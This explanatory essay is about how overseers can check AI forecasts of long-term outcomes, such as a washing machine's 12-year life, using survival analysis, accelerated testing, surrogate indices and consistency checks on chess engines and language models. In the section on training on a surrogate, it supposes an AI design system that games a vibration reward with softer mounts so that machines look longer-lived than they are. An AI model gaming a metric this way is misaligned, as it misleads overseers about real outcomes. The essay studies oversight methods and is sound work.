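*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studies a medical version of this problem. Many patients are in a coma after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest. If the doctors see no chance of recovery, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody can then find out whether the patient would have woken up. Of 2,676 patients at one American hospital, 1,026 had a known outcome and 1,650 did not.

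The researchers built ten models to predict recovery, which differed only in how they handled patients whose outcomes were unknown. For one model, the researchers left those patients out, and for another they assumed that none of them would have recovered. For a third, they gave each of these patients the outcome of the most similar patient who had stayed on life support. For others, they used estimates from a panel of 38 experts. Every approach relied on assumptions that nobody could verify or that were known to be false. The researchers call this label indeterminacy, meaning that there are several ways to fill in the missing answers and no principled reason to choose one.

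All ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with about a 92% or 93% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who didn't. But their predictions differed sharply for the 1,650 patients whose outcomes were unknown. For 323 of them (19.6%), one model gave at most a 1% chance of recovery while another gave more than 10%. Doctors often use 1% as a threshold when they decide whether to continue life support. For one patient, one model predicted over a 70% chance of recovery and another predicted under 5%.

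Some of this disagreement is expected, because the researchers included deliberately optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and ten models will span a wider range than two. The two models that used only known outcomes never disagreed this much. But the model that assumed every withdrawal was correct gave 202 patients at most 1%, while the one that copied similar patients gave them more than 10%. Earlier research has used both assumptions, and testing on patients with known outcomes gave no reason to prefer either. Similarly, several models might be equally good at predicting how long old washing machine designs last, but then predict 8, 12 and 16 years for a design with a new kind of bearing.

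### Withholding a prediction when models disagree

One safeguard is to publish a prediction only when the models agree. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using disagreement to decide when to hand a case to a person or ask for a second opinion. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a formal version called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows".

Suppose a learner has 100 forecasting programs, at least one of which is good. For each question, it compares the predictions of the programs that have done well so far. If these are all within a small distance ε of one another, the learner publishes one of them. Otherwise it withholds its prediction, gets the true answer and uses it to raise or lower the programs' scores. A good program always stays in the group, so every published prediction is within ε of that program's prediction.

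This guarantee depends on somebody supplying the true answer whenever the learner withholds a prediction. If the programs gave definite yes-or-no answers and one of them was never wrong, every disagreement would eliminate at least one program, and the learner would need at most 99 answers. The learner needs many more answers when the programs give probabilities, because a single outcome is weak evidence against a forecast of 60%. For a new washing machine, each answer can take up to 12 years. The manufacturer could still withhold predictions in the meantime, but it wouldn't learn which programs to drop.

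Withholding predictions also leaves many questions unanswered. If doctors ignored the models for every patient who got both a 1% and a 10% estimate, they would have no prediction for about a fifth of cases and would have to rely on the judgement the models were supposed to improve. The manufacturer can set how cautious to be by choosing which programs to include. If it includes every program that fits the old machines, some will probably give different predictions for any really new design, and it will never publish a prediction.

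If the set includes only a few programs, they may agree because they share a mistake. Programs that all assume the new bearing wears like the old one could easily agree on 12 years. The KWIK guarantee doesn't cover this case, because none of the programs is good. According to Arbital, researchers have found it hard to prove such guarantees for anything more complex than a small set of programs or a class of linear formulas. So agreement between large neural networks may be reassuring, but the KWIK guarantee doesn't apply to it.

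### AI forecasters against the best people

Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids leakage, and by 2026 AI systems have a substantial record on such questions. Part of that record comes from ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates others from databases of things like share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) finds that several AI entries are now about as accurate as superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier forecasting studies, with a lot of overlap in the margins of error.

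The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it warns that this estimate gets less reliable over time. It plans to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the reliance on old human predictions its main objection in *Not So Fast*. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company put the Brier score on market questions that spring at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. It also noted that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median in March, but only one was still there in April, after more questions had resolved. These figures are older than the July result and come from a company with a stake in the comparison, but they show how quickly a narrow lead can disappear.

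A system can also do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the current market price, which forecasters are given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked which forecasters had improved on that price by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price. After a correction for testing 527 forecasters, none clearly beat it, not even the superforecaster median. Parity on these questions may therefore partly mean that neither side adds much to the market price, which the manufacturer of a new washing machine would not have.

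An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. Contests can also reward bold bets. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

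Claims based on backtests are weaker. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median (lower is better). Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. Knowing the answers to fewer than 3% of questions of average difficulty could account for the whole difference.

The best AI systems probably now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about current events. How well they do on other kinds of questions is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse on them. The engineer who asks how long the machine would last with a different bearing is asking roughly that kind of question.

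### From months to decades

Almost all of this record covers short periods. For example, the 173 AI entrants in a Metaculus tournament answered questions about events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

Accuracy over a short period may be weak evidence of accuracy over a longer one. The table shows three made-up survival curves, each with 98% of units working after two years.

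| Years after purchase | Wear speeds up sharply | Wear builds up steadily | Risk is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 8 | 29% | 73% | 93% |
| 12 | 2% | 50% | 89% |
| Median life | about 7 years | 12 years | about 72 years |

A system could predict the first two years exactly with any of these curves. An engineer would reject the last one but might well accept either of the others. Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about forecasting in general. They add that backtests of the newest models can cover only the short time since their training cutoff, which pushes researchers towards short-range questions.

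Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. In this comparison, more skilled people could predict about five times as far ahead. But 12 years is nearly 15 times as long as 300 days, and the study doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls after the first year. Accuracy may fall more slowly for washing machines, because wear in a machine is more regular than politics.

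AI systems readily make long-range forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer asked one whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance, with sensible reasons about the number of cold viruses and the slow progress of vaccines. Nobody can score that answer yet. The developers could give the system only information from 2012 and ask it about 2026, but its underlying language model would still have been trained on much of what happened in between. So a clean test of a 12-year forecast from a system released in 2026 can't finish before 2038.

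## Checking a prediction against early and partial outcomes

Some evidence about a 12-year prediction arrives long before anyone can fully check it. A few of the new machines will break down in their first months, and the manufacturer can wear out others in a laboratory. How much people can learn from this evidence about year 12 depends on assumptions about how early wear relates to late wear.

### Machines that still work

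Two years after the launch, nearly all the machines are still running, so their lifetimes are censored observations, known only to be at least two years.

Suppose the manufacturer has records for 100 machines. Five fail in their first year. Another 45 survive it but are only a year old, so nobody knows whether they will survive their second. Of the 50 older machines, four fail in their second year. Counting the 45 young machines as survivors gives a two-year survival rate of 91%, which is too high. Leaving them out gives 46 out of 55, or 84%, which is too low.

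The Kaplan-Meier estimate, published in 1958, includes each machine for as long as it was observed. In the first year, 95 of 100 machines survived, and of the 50 observed through the second year, 46 survived. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated two-year survival rate of 0.95 × 0.92, or about 87%. With more data, the manufacturer calculates a survival rate at every age at which a machine fails and multiplies those rates together.

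The method assumes that machines drop out of the records for reasons unrelated to how soon they would have failed. That is reasonable for machines whose records end only because they are young, but less so if families get rid of machines that have started to rattle. The remaining machines are then in better condition than average, and the estimate comes out too high. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that the Kaplan-Meier estimate can be biased in such cases. More records of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because no one can observe when the discarded machines would have failed.

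### Scoring unfinished lifetimes

To compare early failures with a predicted median, the manufacturer needs a whole survival curve. Engineers often use a Weibull curve, in which the probability that a machine still works after t years is

2^(−(t/m)^k),

where m is the median life and the shape k sets how the risk of failure changes with age. A shape of 1 gives a constant risk. A shape of 2 makes the risk grow in proportion to age, as in the earlier example in which wear builds up.

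With a shape of 2 and a median of 12 years, the chance of lasting two years is 2^(−1/36), or 98.1%, so about 19 of 1,000 machines fail in that time. With a median of 6 years, the chance is 2^(−1/9), or 92.6%, and about 74 fail. The table gives the expected number of failures for several medians.

| Median life | Failures by year 1 | Failures by year 2 | Failures by year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 19 | 74 | 382 |
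| 8 years | 11 | 42 | 237 |
| 10 years | 7 | 27 | 159 |
| 12 years | 5 | 19 | 113 |
| 16 years | 3 | 11 | 65 |

If machines fail independently, chance will rarely move a count of 19 by more than 9, or a count of 74 by more than 17. So if about 20 machines fail in two years, the manufacturer can reject a median of 6 years and probably 8 as well. It can't yet choose confidently between 10, 12 and 16 years, but it could by year five. These conclusions could be wrong if many machines fail for the same reason, such as a bad batch of seals.

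A proper scoring rule allows the same comparison before the surviving machines fail. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) convert a forecast into probabilities of what the manufacturer could have observed and score those probabilities. The logarithmic score adds up a penalty for each machine, and a lower total is better. For a machine that still works at age t, the penalty is −ln S(t), where S(t) is the forecast probability of lasting that long. For a machine that fails at age t, the penalty is −ln f(t), where f(t) is the forecast probability density at that age.

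Each machine still running at year two adds 0.019 to the 12-year forecast's penalty and 0.077 to the 6-year forecast's. A machine that fails at year one adds 4.65 and 3.28, respectively. One early failure therefore offsets the advantage the 12-year forecast gains from about 24 survivors, and the two forecasts have equal total penalties at roughly 40 failures per 1,000 machines.

The Brier score needs a different adjustment because it depends on whether each machine still works at, say, year 10, which is unknown for a machine that its owner scrapped in working order at year 6. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring* describes the usual solution, which gives such machines a weight of zero and makes the others count for more. Suppose scrapping alone would leave 80% of machines under observation at year 4 and 60% at year 10. A machine that fails at year 4 then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and one that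 still works at year 10 counts 1/0.6 = 1.67 times. Two years after the launch, nobody has observed any machine for ten years, so the year-10 weight would be 1/0 and the ten-year Brier score can't be calculated.

Some popular scores for censored lifetimes don't always reward honest probabilities. Jonkers and colleagues cite earlier research that found this fault in standard versions of the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over time. In their own experiments, scores weighted using the forecast being tested sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

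The concordance index, another common measure, doesn't test whether predicted lifetimes are the right length. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) defines it as the probability that, for a random pair of units, a model gives the higher risk to the one that fails first. Doubling every predicted lifetime would therefore leave the index unchanged. A manufacturer could use it to decide which of two designs will last longer, but not whether a prediction of 12 years is right.

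### Wear that starts in year eight

Suppose the door seal begins to harden after eight years and from then on gives each machine a 30% chance of failing every year, on top of ordinary wear. The median life falls from 12 years to about 8.9, and the share of machines still working at year 12 falls from 50% to 12%.

The survival curves with and without the hardening seal are identical until year eight. Both imply 19 failures per 1,000 machines by year two and 265 by year eight. Any record of failures from those years is as likely under one curve as under the other, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds unchanged, however many machines it covers. Approval from a rater with no opinion leaves the odds unchanged for the same reason. Jonkers and colleagues prove more generally that even the best possible score on censored data can establish a forecast's correctness only for ages at which units could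 still have been under observation.

The two-year record can therefore refute a prediction much more easily than it can confirm one. Seventy-four failures would count against the 12-year prediction under almost any plausible theory of wear, but nineteen failures support it only if the engineers have reason to believe that wear will continue on the same curve.

### Speeding up the wear

Engineers can look for late failures by wearing machines out faster than their owners would. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing machine agitator bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 16 loads a day, or 112 a week, the median falls to about 10 months. Engineers can also stop the test before most of the bearings fail, so they may learn something useful within weeks.

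This calculation assumes that a bearing fails after the same number of loads no matter how quickly they follow one another. Escobar and Meeker point out that a toaster has to cool down between uses or the heat will shorten its life, and that some copier parts last for more copies when people print faster. Products can also deteriorate while idle. After 10 months of constant washing, the bearing has done 12 years of work, but the rubber seal is only 10 months old. If the seal hardens with time rather than with use, this test won't reveal a problem that appears in year eight.

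Heat can speed up the ageing of rubber. The Arrhenius formula, which describes how temperature affects the rate of a chemical reaction, gives the acceleration factor as

exp[11,605 × E × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)].

T₁ is the temperature in normal use and T₂ is the temperature in the test, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy molecules need to react. The higher E is, the more heat speeds up the reaction.

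Suppose a seal normally operates at 40 °C and the manufacturer tests it at 85 °C. The seal ages about 26 times as fast in the test if its activation energy is 0.7 eV, but only about 10 times as fast if it is 0.5 eV. If half the seals fail within 169 days at 85 °C, their median life at 40 °C could therefore be about 12 years at 0.7 eV or under 5 years at 0.5 eV. A test at one temperature doesn't measure the activation energy. Escobar and Meeker describe a real electronic component with an adhesive bond. Raising its temperature from 50 to 120 °C speeds up ageing 12.9 times at 0.4 eV and 46.4 times at 0.6 eV, and past experience with the product was consistent with any activation energy in that range.

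Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures, but the cooler tests produce few failures. In another of Escobar and Meeker's examples, 14 of 15 electronic devices failed at 80 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 10 of 100 at 40 °C. None of 30 failed at 10 °C, the temperature at which the manufacturer wanted to know their reliability. The researchers had to extrapolate from the hotter tests, with almost no data to show whether the trend changed at lower temperatures.

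An Arrhenius plot bends if two processes with different activation energies are at work. Suppose that at 40 °C, hardening, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, would destroy a seal after 24 years, while detergent attack, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, would destroy it after 8 years. At 85 °C, hardening is 26 times as fast and takes 11 months, but detergent attack is only 4 times as fast and takes two years. Every seal in the test therefore fails from hardening. An engineer who multiplies 11 months by 26 will report a life of 24 years, but the seals in people's homes will fail from detergent attack after 8 years.

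High stress can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. In a test of light-emitting diodes, the hottest units failed in a new way, and engineers who included them in the analysis got physically impossible lifetime estimates. Escobar and Meeker quote Evans's 1991 warning that acceleration factors of 10 are reasonable, but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". The bearing test's factor of 14 and the seal test's possible factor of 26 are both above 10.

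Even so, an accelerated test helps the overseer a lot. She had no opinion about whether 12 years was right, but a chemist can have an informed opinion about the activation energy of a type of rubber and can test it by experiment. The test also gives an estimate that doesn't come from the AI system, as long as the engineers don't ask the same system for the activation energy.

### Battery life

Measuring the machines' condition might detect wear that hasn't yet caused failures, which failure counts can't do. The best-documented example is the lithium-ion battery, which researchers can run through its whole life in a laboratory in months or years. They measure that life as the number of charge and discharge cycles before capacity drops to a set share of the original, often 80%.

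In a 2019 Nature Energy study, Severson and colleagues predicted the cycle life of batteries from their first 100 cycles, before they had lost much capacity. *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches* (Patil, 2026) reports that their model used voltage curves from the early cycles and had a test error of 9.1%. That was impressive for cells whose lives ranged from 150 to 2,300 cycles. However, *Improved Battery Cycle Life Prediction Using a Hybrid Data‐Driven Model* reports that all 124 cells were the same commercial model at the same temperature, with different fast-charging routines. The equivalent for washing machines would be predicting the life of more units of a model that people already own.

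In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how long new battery designs would last. Nature published the study in February 2026. They trained their system on public data about small cylindrical cells and tested it on 123 pouch cells made by Farasis Energy, which had at least 20 times the capacity. These pouch cells fell into 37 groups, each with one cell type and one set of operating conditions. The system had to predict the average life of each group, which the researchers defined as the number of cycles before capacity fell to 90%.

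The system has three components, and they work in a loop:

- The Learner chooses the groups that would be most informative to test. Researchers build those cells and run them for only 50 cycles.
- The Interpreter fits a physical model of a battery to the measurements. It extracts 14 physical properties at the first cycle, such as the resistance of a film on the negative electrode, and the change in each by cycle 50.
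- The Oracle, which has learned from the old cylindrical cells how such properties relate to cycle life, predicts how long the tested cells will last.

The Learner then uses the Oracle's predictions in place of real results to predict the remaining groups, which need no prototypes. Because the system uses only the first 50 cycles, it can't benefit from the kind of leak that full ageing records cause.

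Farasis had already tested the cells, so the researchers could compare every prediction with the actual result. The root-mean-square error in the table gives extra weight to large errors.

| Groups | Number | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for 50 cycles | 26 | 7.1% | 56 cycles |
| Not tested | 11 | 7.4% | 142 cycles |
| All | 37 | 7.2% | 91 cycles |

An error of about 7% would put a 12-year prediction within a year of the truth on average. The result is also encouraging because the old and new cells aged differently. Most of the cylindrical cells lost capacity at a steady or slowing rate, whereas most of the Farasis cells declined steadily at first and then faster. This resembles the seal that hardens in year eight, yet the system still predicted the cells' lives well from their first 50 cycles. The later decline must have been related to something measurable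 at the start that a failure count would have missed.

The result for untested groups is less impressive than it sounds. The Learner's only inputs for them are the temperature and the speeds of charging and discharging, so its predictions can't account for a new electrode material. The researchers also spread their tests across the cell types, testing three of the five groups of one type, for example. Most of the untested groups were therefore probably cells of a type that the researchers had tested under other conditions. Some of the eight "types" are also separate production batches of the same basic design. The average percentage errors are similar, but the root-mean-square error is two and a half times as large for the untested groups, which suggests that some predictions were off by many cycles.

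Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method would cut testing time from 1,333 days to 33 and energy use from 8.5 megawatt-hours to 0.5, savings of 98% and 95%. They assume that an average cell lasts 1,000 two-hour cycles and that a laboratory can test eight cells at once. Under different assumptions, including faster cycles, they estimate an energy saving of 88%. Farasis funded the study and provided the cells, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data*. Some design details are confidential, which will make it harder for others to repeat the work on new cells.

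Newer systems use more data, but still not much. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2026) describes the largest collection of battery lifetimes so far, with 977 batteries under 532 ageing conditions, 418 of which have only one battery. The developers train a general model on 13 lithium-ion datasets, then adapt it to each new setting using some batteries from that setting whose lifetimes are known. The adapted versions beat the strongest competitor by 24.8% on average. The manufacturer of a washing machine that nobody has owned yet has no known lifetimes to use for this adaptation.

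Fifty cycles is 5% of a 1,000-cycle life, and 5% of 12 years is about seven months. To copy the battery method, the manufacturer would need complete life histories of many older machines, a good physical model of how bearings and seals wear, and seven months of detailed measurements. This is probably the most promising direct check on the 12-year prediction, but no study has shown that it works for washing machines, which have more parts than a battery and more ways to fail.

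### Surrogates

Vibration after seven months would be a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Economists and technology companies use surrogates to estimate the long-term effect of a change, and they have learned from experience when this works.

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang's surrogate index combines several early measurements into a single prediction of a later outcome. Suppose old records show that machines with low vibration at seven months lasted 14 years on average and the rest lasted 9. The manufacturer now builds machines with either the old bearing or a new one, chosen at random. At seven months, 40% of the machines with the old bearing and 80% of those with the new one have low vibration. The index predicts an average life of 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 9 = 11 years for the old bearing and 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 9 = 13 years for the new one, so the new bearing seems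 to add two years.

The crucial condition is that the bearing affects lifetime only through what the early measurements capture. Once a machine's vibration is known, knowing which bearing it has should not improve the prediction of its lifetime. If the new bearing also sheds metal dust that slowly ruins the seal, the condition fails and the two years may not be real. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further conditions. The choice of bearing must be as good as random, and vibration must relate to lifetime in the same way in the old records and the new machines.

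Measuring more things, such as temperature and leakage, makes the measurements more likely to capture the whole effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a different problem that extra measurements don't remove. Households that wash less may have machines that vibrate less and last longer. Vibration would then predict lifetime partly because it reflects how much people use the machine, and a bearing that reduces vibration would extend the machine's life by less than the index predicts.

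Surrogate indexes can nevertheless work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested one against a company's actual revenue from its customers over 18 months. After the first month, the index already gave estimates that the researchers couldn't distinguish from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months didn't detectably beat what the company was already doing.

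The best-known failures come from online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Facebook used fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait, when ranking posts for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than others on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. This is an example of what statisticians call a surrogate paradox, because anyone who used one-month activity as a surrogate for long-term activity would have wrongly concluded that removing the checks increased it.

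Sigerson and colleagues based their report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who thought such reversals were rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. But two months is only about four times as long as two weeks, while 12 years is about 20 times as long as seven months. The evidence is also biased, because companies usually stop an experiment early if it is going badly and so rarely learn how those changes would have turned out.

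The experts agreed that reversals are more common for aggressive attempts to make money from game players, some pricing experiments, and changes that affect content quality. In the Facebook case, the change improved the early numbers by giving up something that mattered later. A manufacturer could do the same, for instance with a lubricant that keeps a bearing quiet for two years and then breaks down.

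The workshop also concluded that nobody can validate a surrogate index without at least some long-run experiments, and that an index from one kind of experiment can be misleading in another. An index that works for new bearings might not work for new seals. These indexes often produce narrow error margins that don't account for this kind of error, so an overseer who sees "13 years, plus or minus 0.3" may be more confident than she should be.

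### Training on a surrogate

Once people start to optimise a surrogate, it can stop predicting the outcome. One participant in the workshop called this "metric gaming". A company might find that people who use its app at day 7 tend to still be using it at day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will open the app on day 7, but the extra users won't have the interest that kept earlier users coming back.

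The same could happen to an AI system that designs washing machines and earns a reward for low vibration at seven months. It might learn to make better bearings or to put softer rubber mounts under the drum. Suppose the mounts lower every machine's vibration but don't make the bearings last longer. The surrogate index then rises from 11 years to 14, while the machines still last 11. The index is wrong because it relies on a relationship between vibration and lifetime that came from machines whose designers weren't trying to exploit it.

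Choosing the design with the best early result can mislead people even if the system does nothing clever. Suppose the true average lifespans of 100 candidate designs vary with a standard deviation of one year, and an early test estimates each one without bias but with a standard error of two years. If both the true averages and the errors are normally distributed, the design with the best test result will look about 5.6 years better than average but will be only about 1.1 years better, because most of its apparent advantage is luck. Engineers can correct for this if they know how large the test's errors tend to be, but to measure those errors they need some machines that have run until they failed.

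If a system only makes predictions and developers reward it for predicting failures in the first two years, its answer about year 12 doesn't affect the reward. That answer may still improve if the system learns from early failures how bearings wear, or it may stay at whatever figure sounded best to raters.

The manufacturer can reduce these risks by keeping some measurements out of training. For example, it could train the system on vibration and use the wear found inside dismantled bearings only to check the system's predictions. It could also keep a few hundred machines running for their whole lives and compare each year's failures with the survival curve the system predicted at the start. If developers also start training the system on the wear data, good results on that data will be weaker evidence, and the overseer will need a new measurement that wasn't used in training.

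## Checking whether predictions agree with one another

An overseer can find some errors before the outcomes are known, because a system's predictions sometimes contradict one another. Suppose the system gives a new washing machine a 75% chance of lasting five years and, when asked separately, an 80% chance of lasting ten. Every machine that lasts ten years has also lasted five, so the second number can't be higher than the first. The overseer can tell that at least one of them is wrong without having an opinion about either. Researchers call this kind of test a consistency check.

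### Rules that the unknown answers must obey

Fluri and colleagues put the idea in a general form. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be questions whose true answers nobody knows. A check consists of two relations, P and Q, chosen so that whenever P holds between the questions, Q must hold between the true answers. A system f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

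People must be able to verify both relations, but they don't need to know any of the answers. If the system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, because the correct answers satisfy Q, but the violation doesn't show which one.

For the washing machine, let S(t) be the probability that a unit still works after t years. One rule is that S(10) can't exceed S(5). Another is that

S(10) = S(5) × (the chance of reaching ten years, given that the unit has reached five).

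On the earlier survival curve in which wear builds up, with a median of 12 years, S(5) is 89% and S(10) is 62%. A unit that has lasted five years must therefore have about a 70% chance of lasting ten. If the system puts that chance at 80%, its answers imply that 71% of units last ten years, which contradicts the 62% it gave when asked directly.

The relation between the questions has to be exact. "Fails within five years" and "still works after five years" look like opposites, but a family may scrap a working machine in year three, so answers of 30% and 60% would be reasonable unless the questions specify how to count scrapped machines. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error. Looser rules would catch more errors but also raise false alarms. For example, a machine usually lasts longer in a home that does four loads a week than in one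 that does eight, but an engineer would have to look at each violation of this rule because some parts deteriorate in idle machines too.

The scheme also assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes. If the manufacturer fits a better bearing because of a prediction of 8 years, the machine may last 12 years, and comparing predictions from before and after that decision would be misleading.

### Chess positions that should be equivalent

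Researchers can use chess engines to test whether these checks find errors in a system more capable than its overseers. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win). People can't tell whether a rating is right, but they know that equivalent positions should get the same rating. For example, if a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change who should win.

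The researchers generated 200,000 such boards, rotated and reflected each one, and recorded the largest difference between the engine's ratings. The difference exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of the boards, 0.25 for 0.6%, and 0.5 (a quarter of the whole scale) for 0.09%, or about 180 boards.

They also checked whether the rating stayed roughly the same after the engine's recommended move, as it should if that move is the best one. It usually did, but the check exposed one mistake that could have lost a game. In a position from a master-level game, the engine recommended a move for Black that gave White an opportunity for checkmate, and Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after that move.

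The engine became more consistent when it had more time to search, but only slowly. With eight times as much search, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The researchers then switched from random boards to a genetic algorithm, which keeps altering the boards that produce the largest disagreements. The table compares the two methods on an engine with four times the default amount of search.

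| Difference in rating | Random boards | Adversarial search (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| Over 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| Over 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Over 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

The adversarial search found fewer small disagreements but several times as many large ones. A system that rarely fails on random questions can therefore still make severe errors that a deliberate search would find. The engine would still beat any human player, however, so a contradiction doesn't prove that a system is bad.

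### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

The same researchers tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about the future. For example, they asked the models whether more than half of US senators would be women in 2035, and also whether half or fewer would be. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
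|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When the researchers repeated identical questions, random variation in the answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found by rewording the questions.

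GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule, which Fluri and colleagues take as a sign that more complex checks could keep finding errors as models improve. But the rows aren't directly comparable, and some of the difference between them comes from how the researchers scaled violations. For an event and its opposite, a violation is strong if their probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap between two products, so a gap of more than 4 points counts as strong.

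In the bail experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from real American records. The researchers then made each record better or worse, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. People can tell that something is wrong with such a pair of decisions without knowing whether the suspect would have reoffended.

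The model was more consistent about bail than about future events, probably because each record contained only a few facts, and a simple rule, even a bad one, can treat a few facts consistently.

In a third experiment, targeted tests again revealed more inconsistencies than random ones. A model that predicted human rights violations from the facts of European court cases rarely changed its prediction when the researchers reworded a random fact. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its predictions that no violation had occurred.

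### Measuring a contradiction by a trader's profit

Researchers need a common unit to compare different kinds of contradictions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the profit a trader could make from each contradiction.

Suppose the system gives a 30% chance that the washing machine fails within five years and an 80% chance that it lasts longer, and is willing to buy bets on these outcomes for 0.30 and 0.80. Each bet pays 1 if it wins. A trader who sells the system both bets collects 1.10. Exactly one bet wins, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.10 whatever happens to the machine. This guaranteed profit, called arbitrage, is possible only because the two probabilities contradict each other.

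The measure itself uses a slightly different market, in which traders earn money by correcting probabilities. A trader who moves a probability from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The size of a contradiction is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. In the example, the best plan is to move failure to 24.7% and survival to 75.3%, which earns about 0.0135 in either case. For an event with probability p whose opposite has probability q, the guaranteed profit is

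−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. A trader could make roughly 0.01 from probabilities of 50% and 60%.

This measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. If the system gave a 1% chance of failure in the first year and an 89% chance of surviving it, the total would also be 10 points short of 100%, but the guaranteed profit would be 0.057, about four times as much. This weighting seems sensible for a manufacturer that offers a warranty.

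### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be accurate?

Paleka and colleagues then checked whether systems with fewer contradictions also made better predictions. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

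The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's contradictions, measured by arbitrage, and its Brier score. A value near 1 means the forecasters with the largest contradictions were the least accurate.

| Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A and B equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
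| The chance of A and B fits the chances of each alone | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

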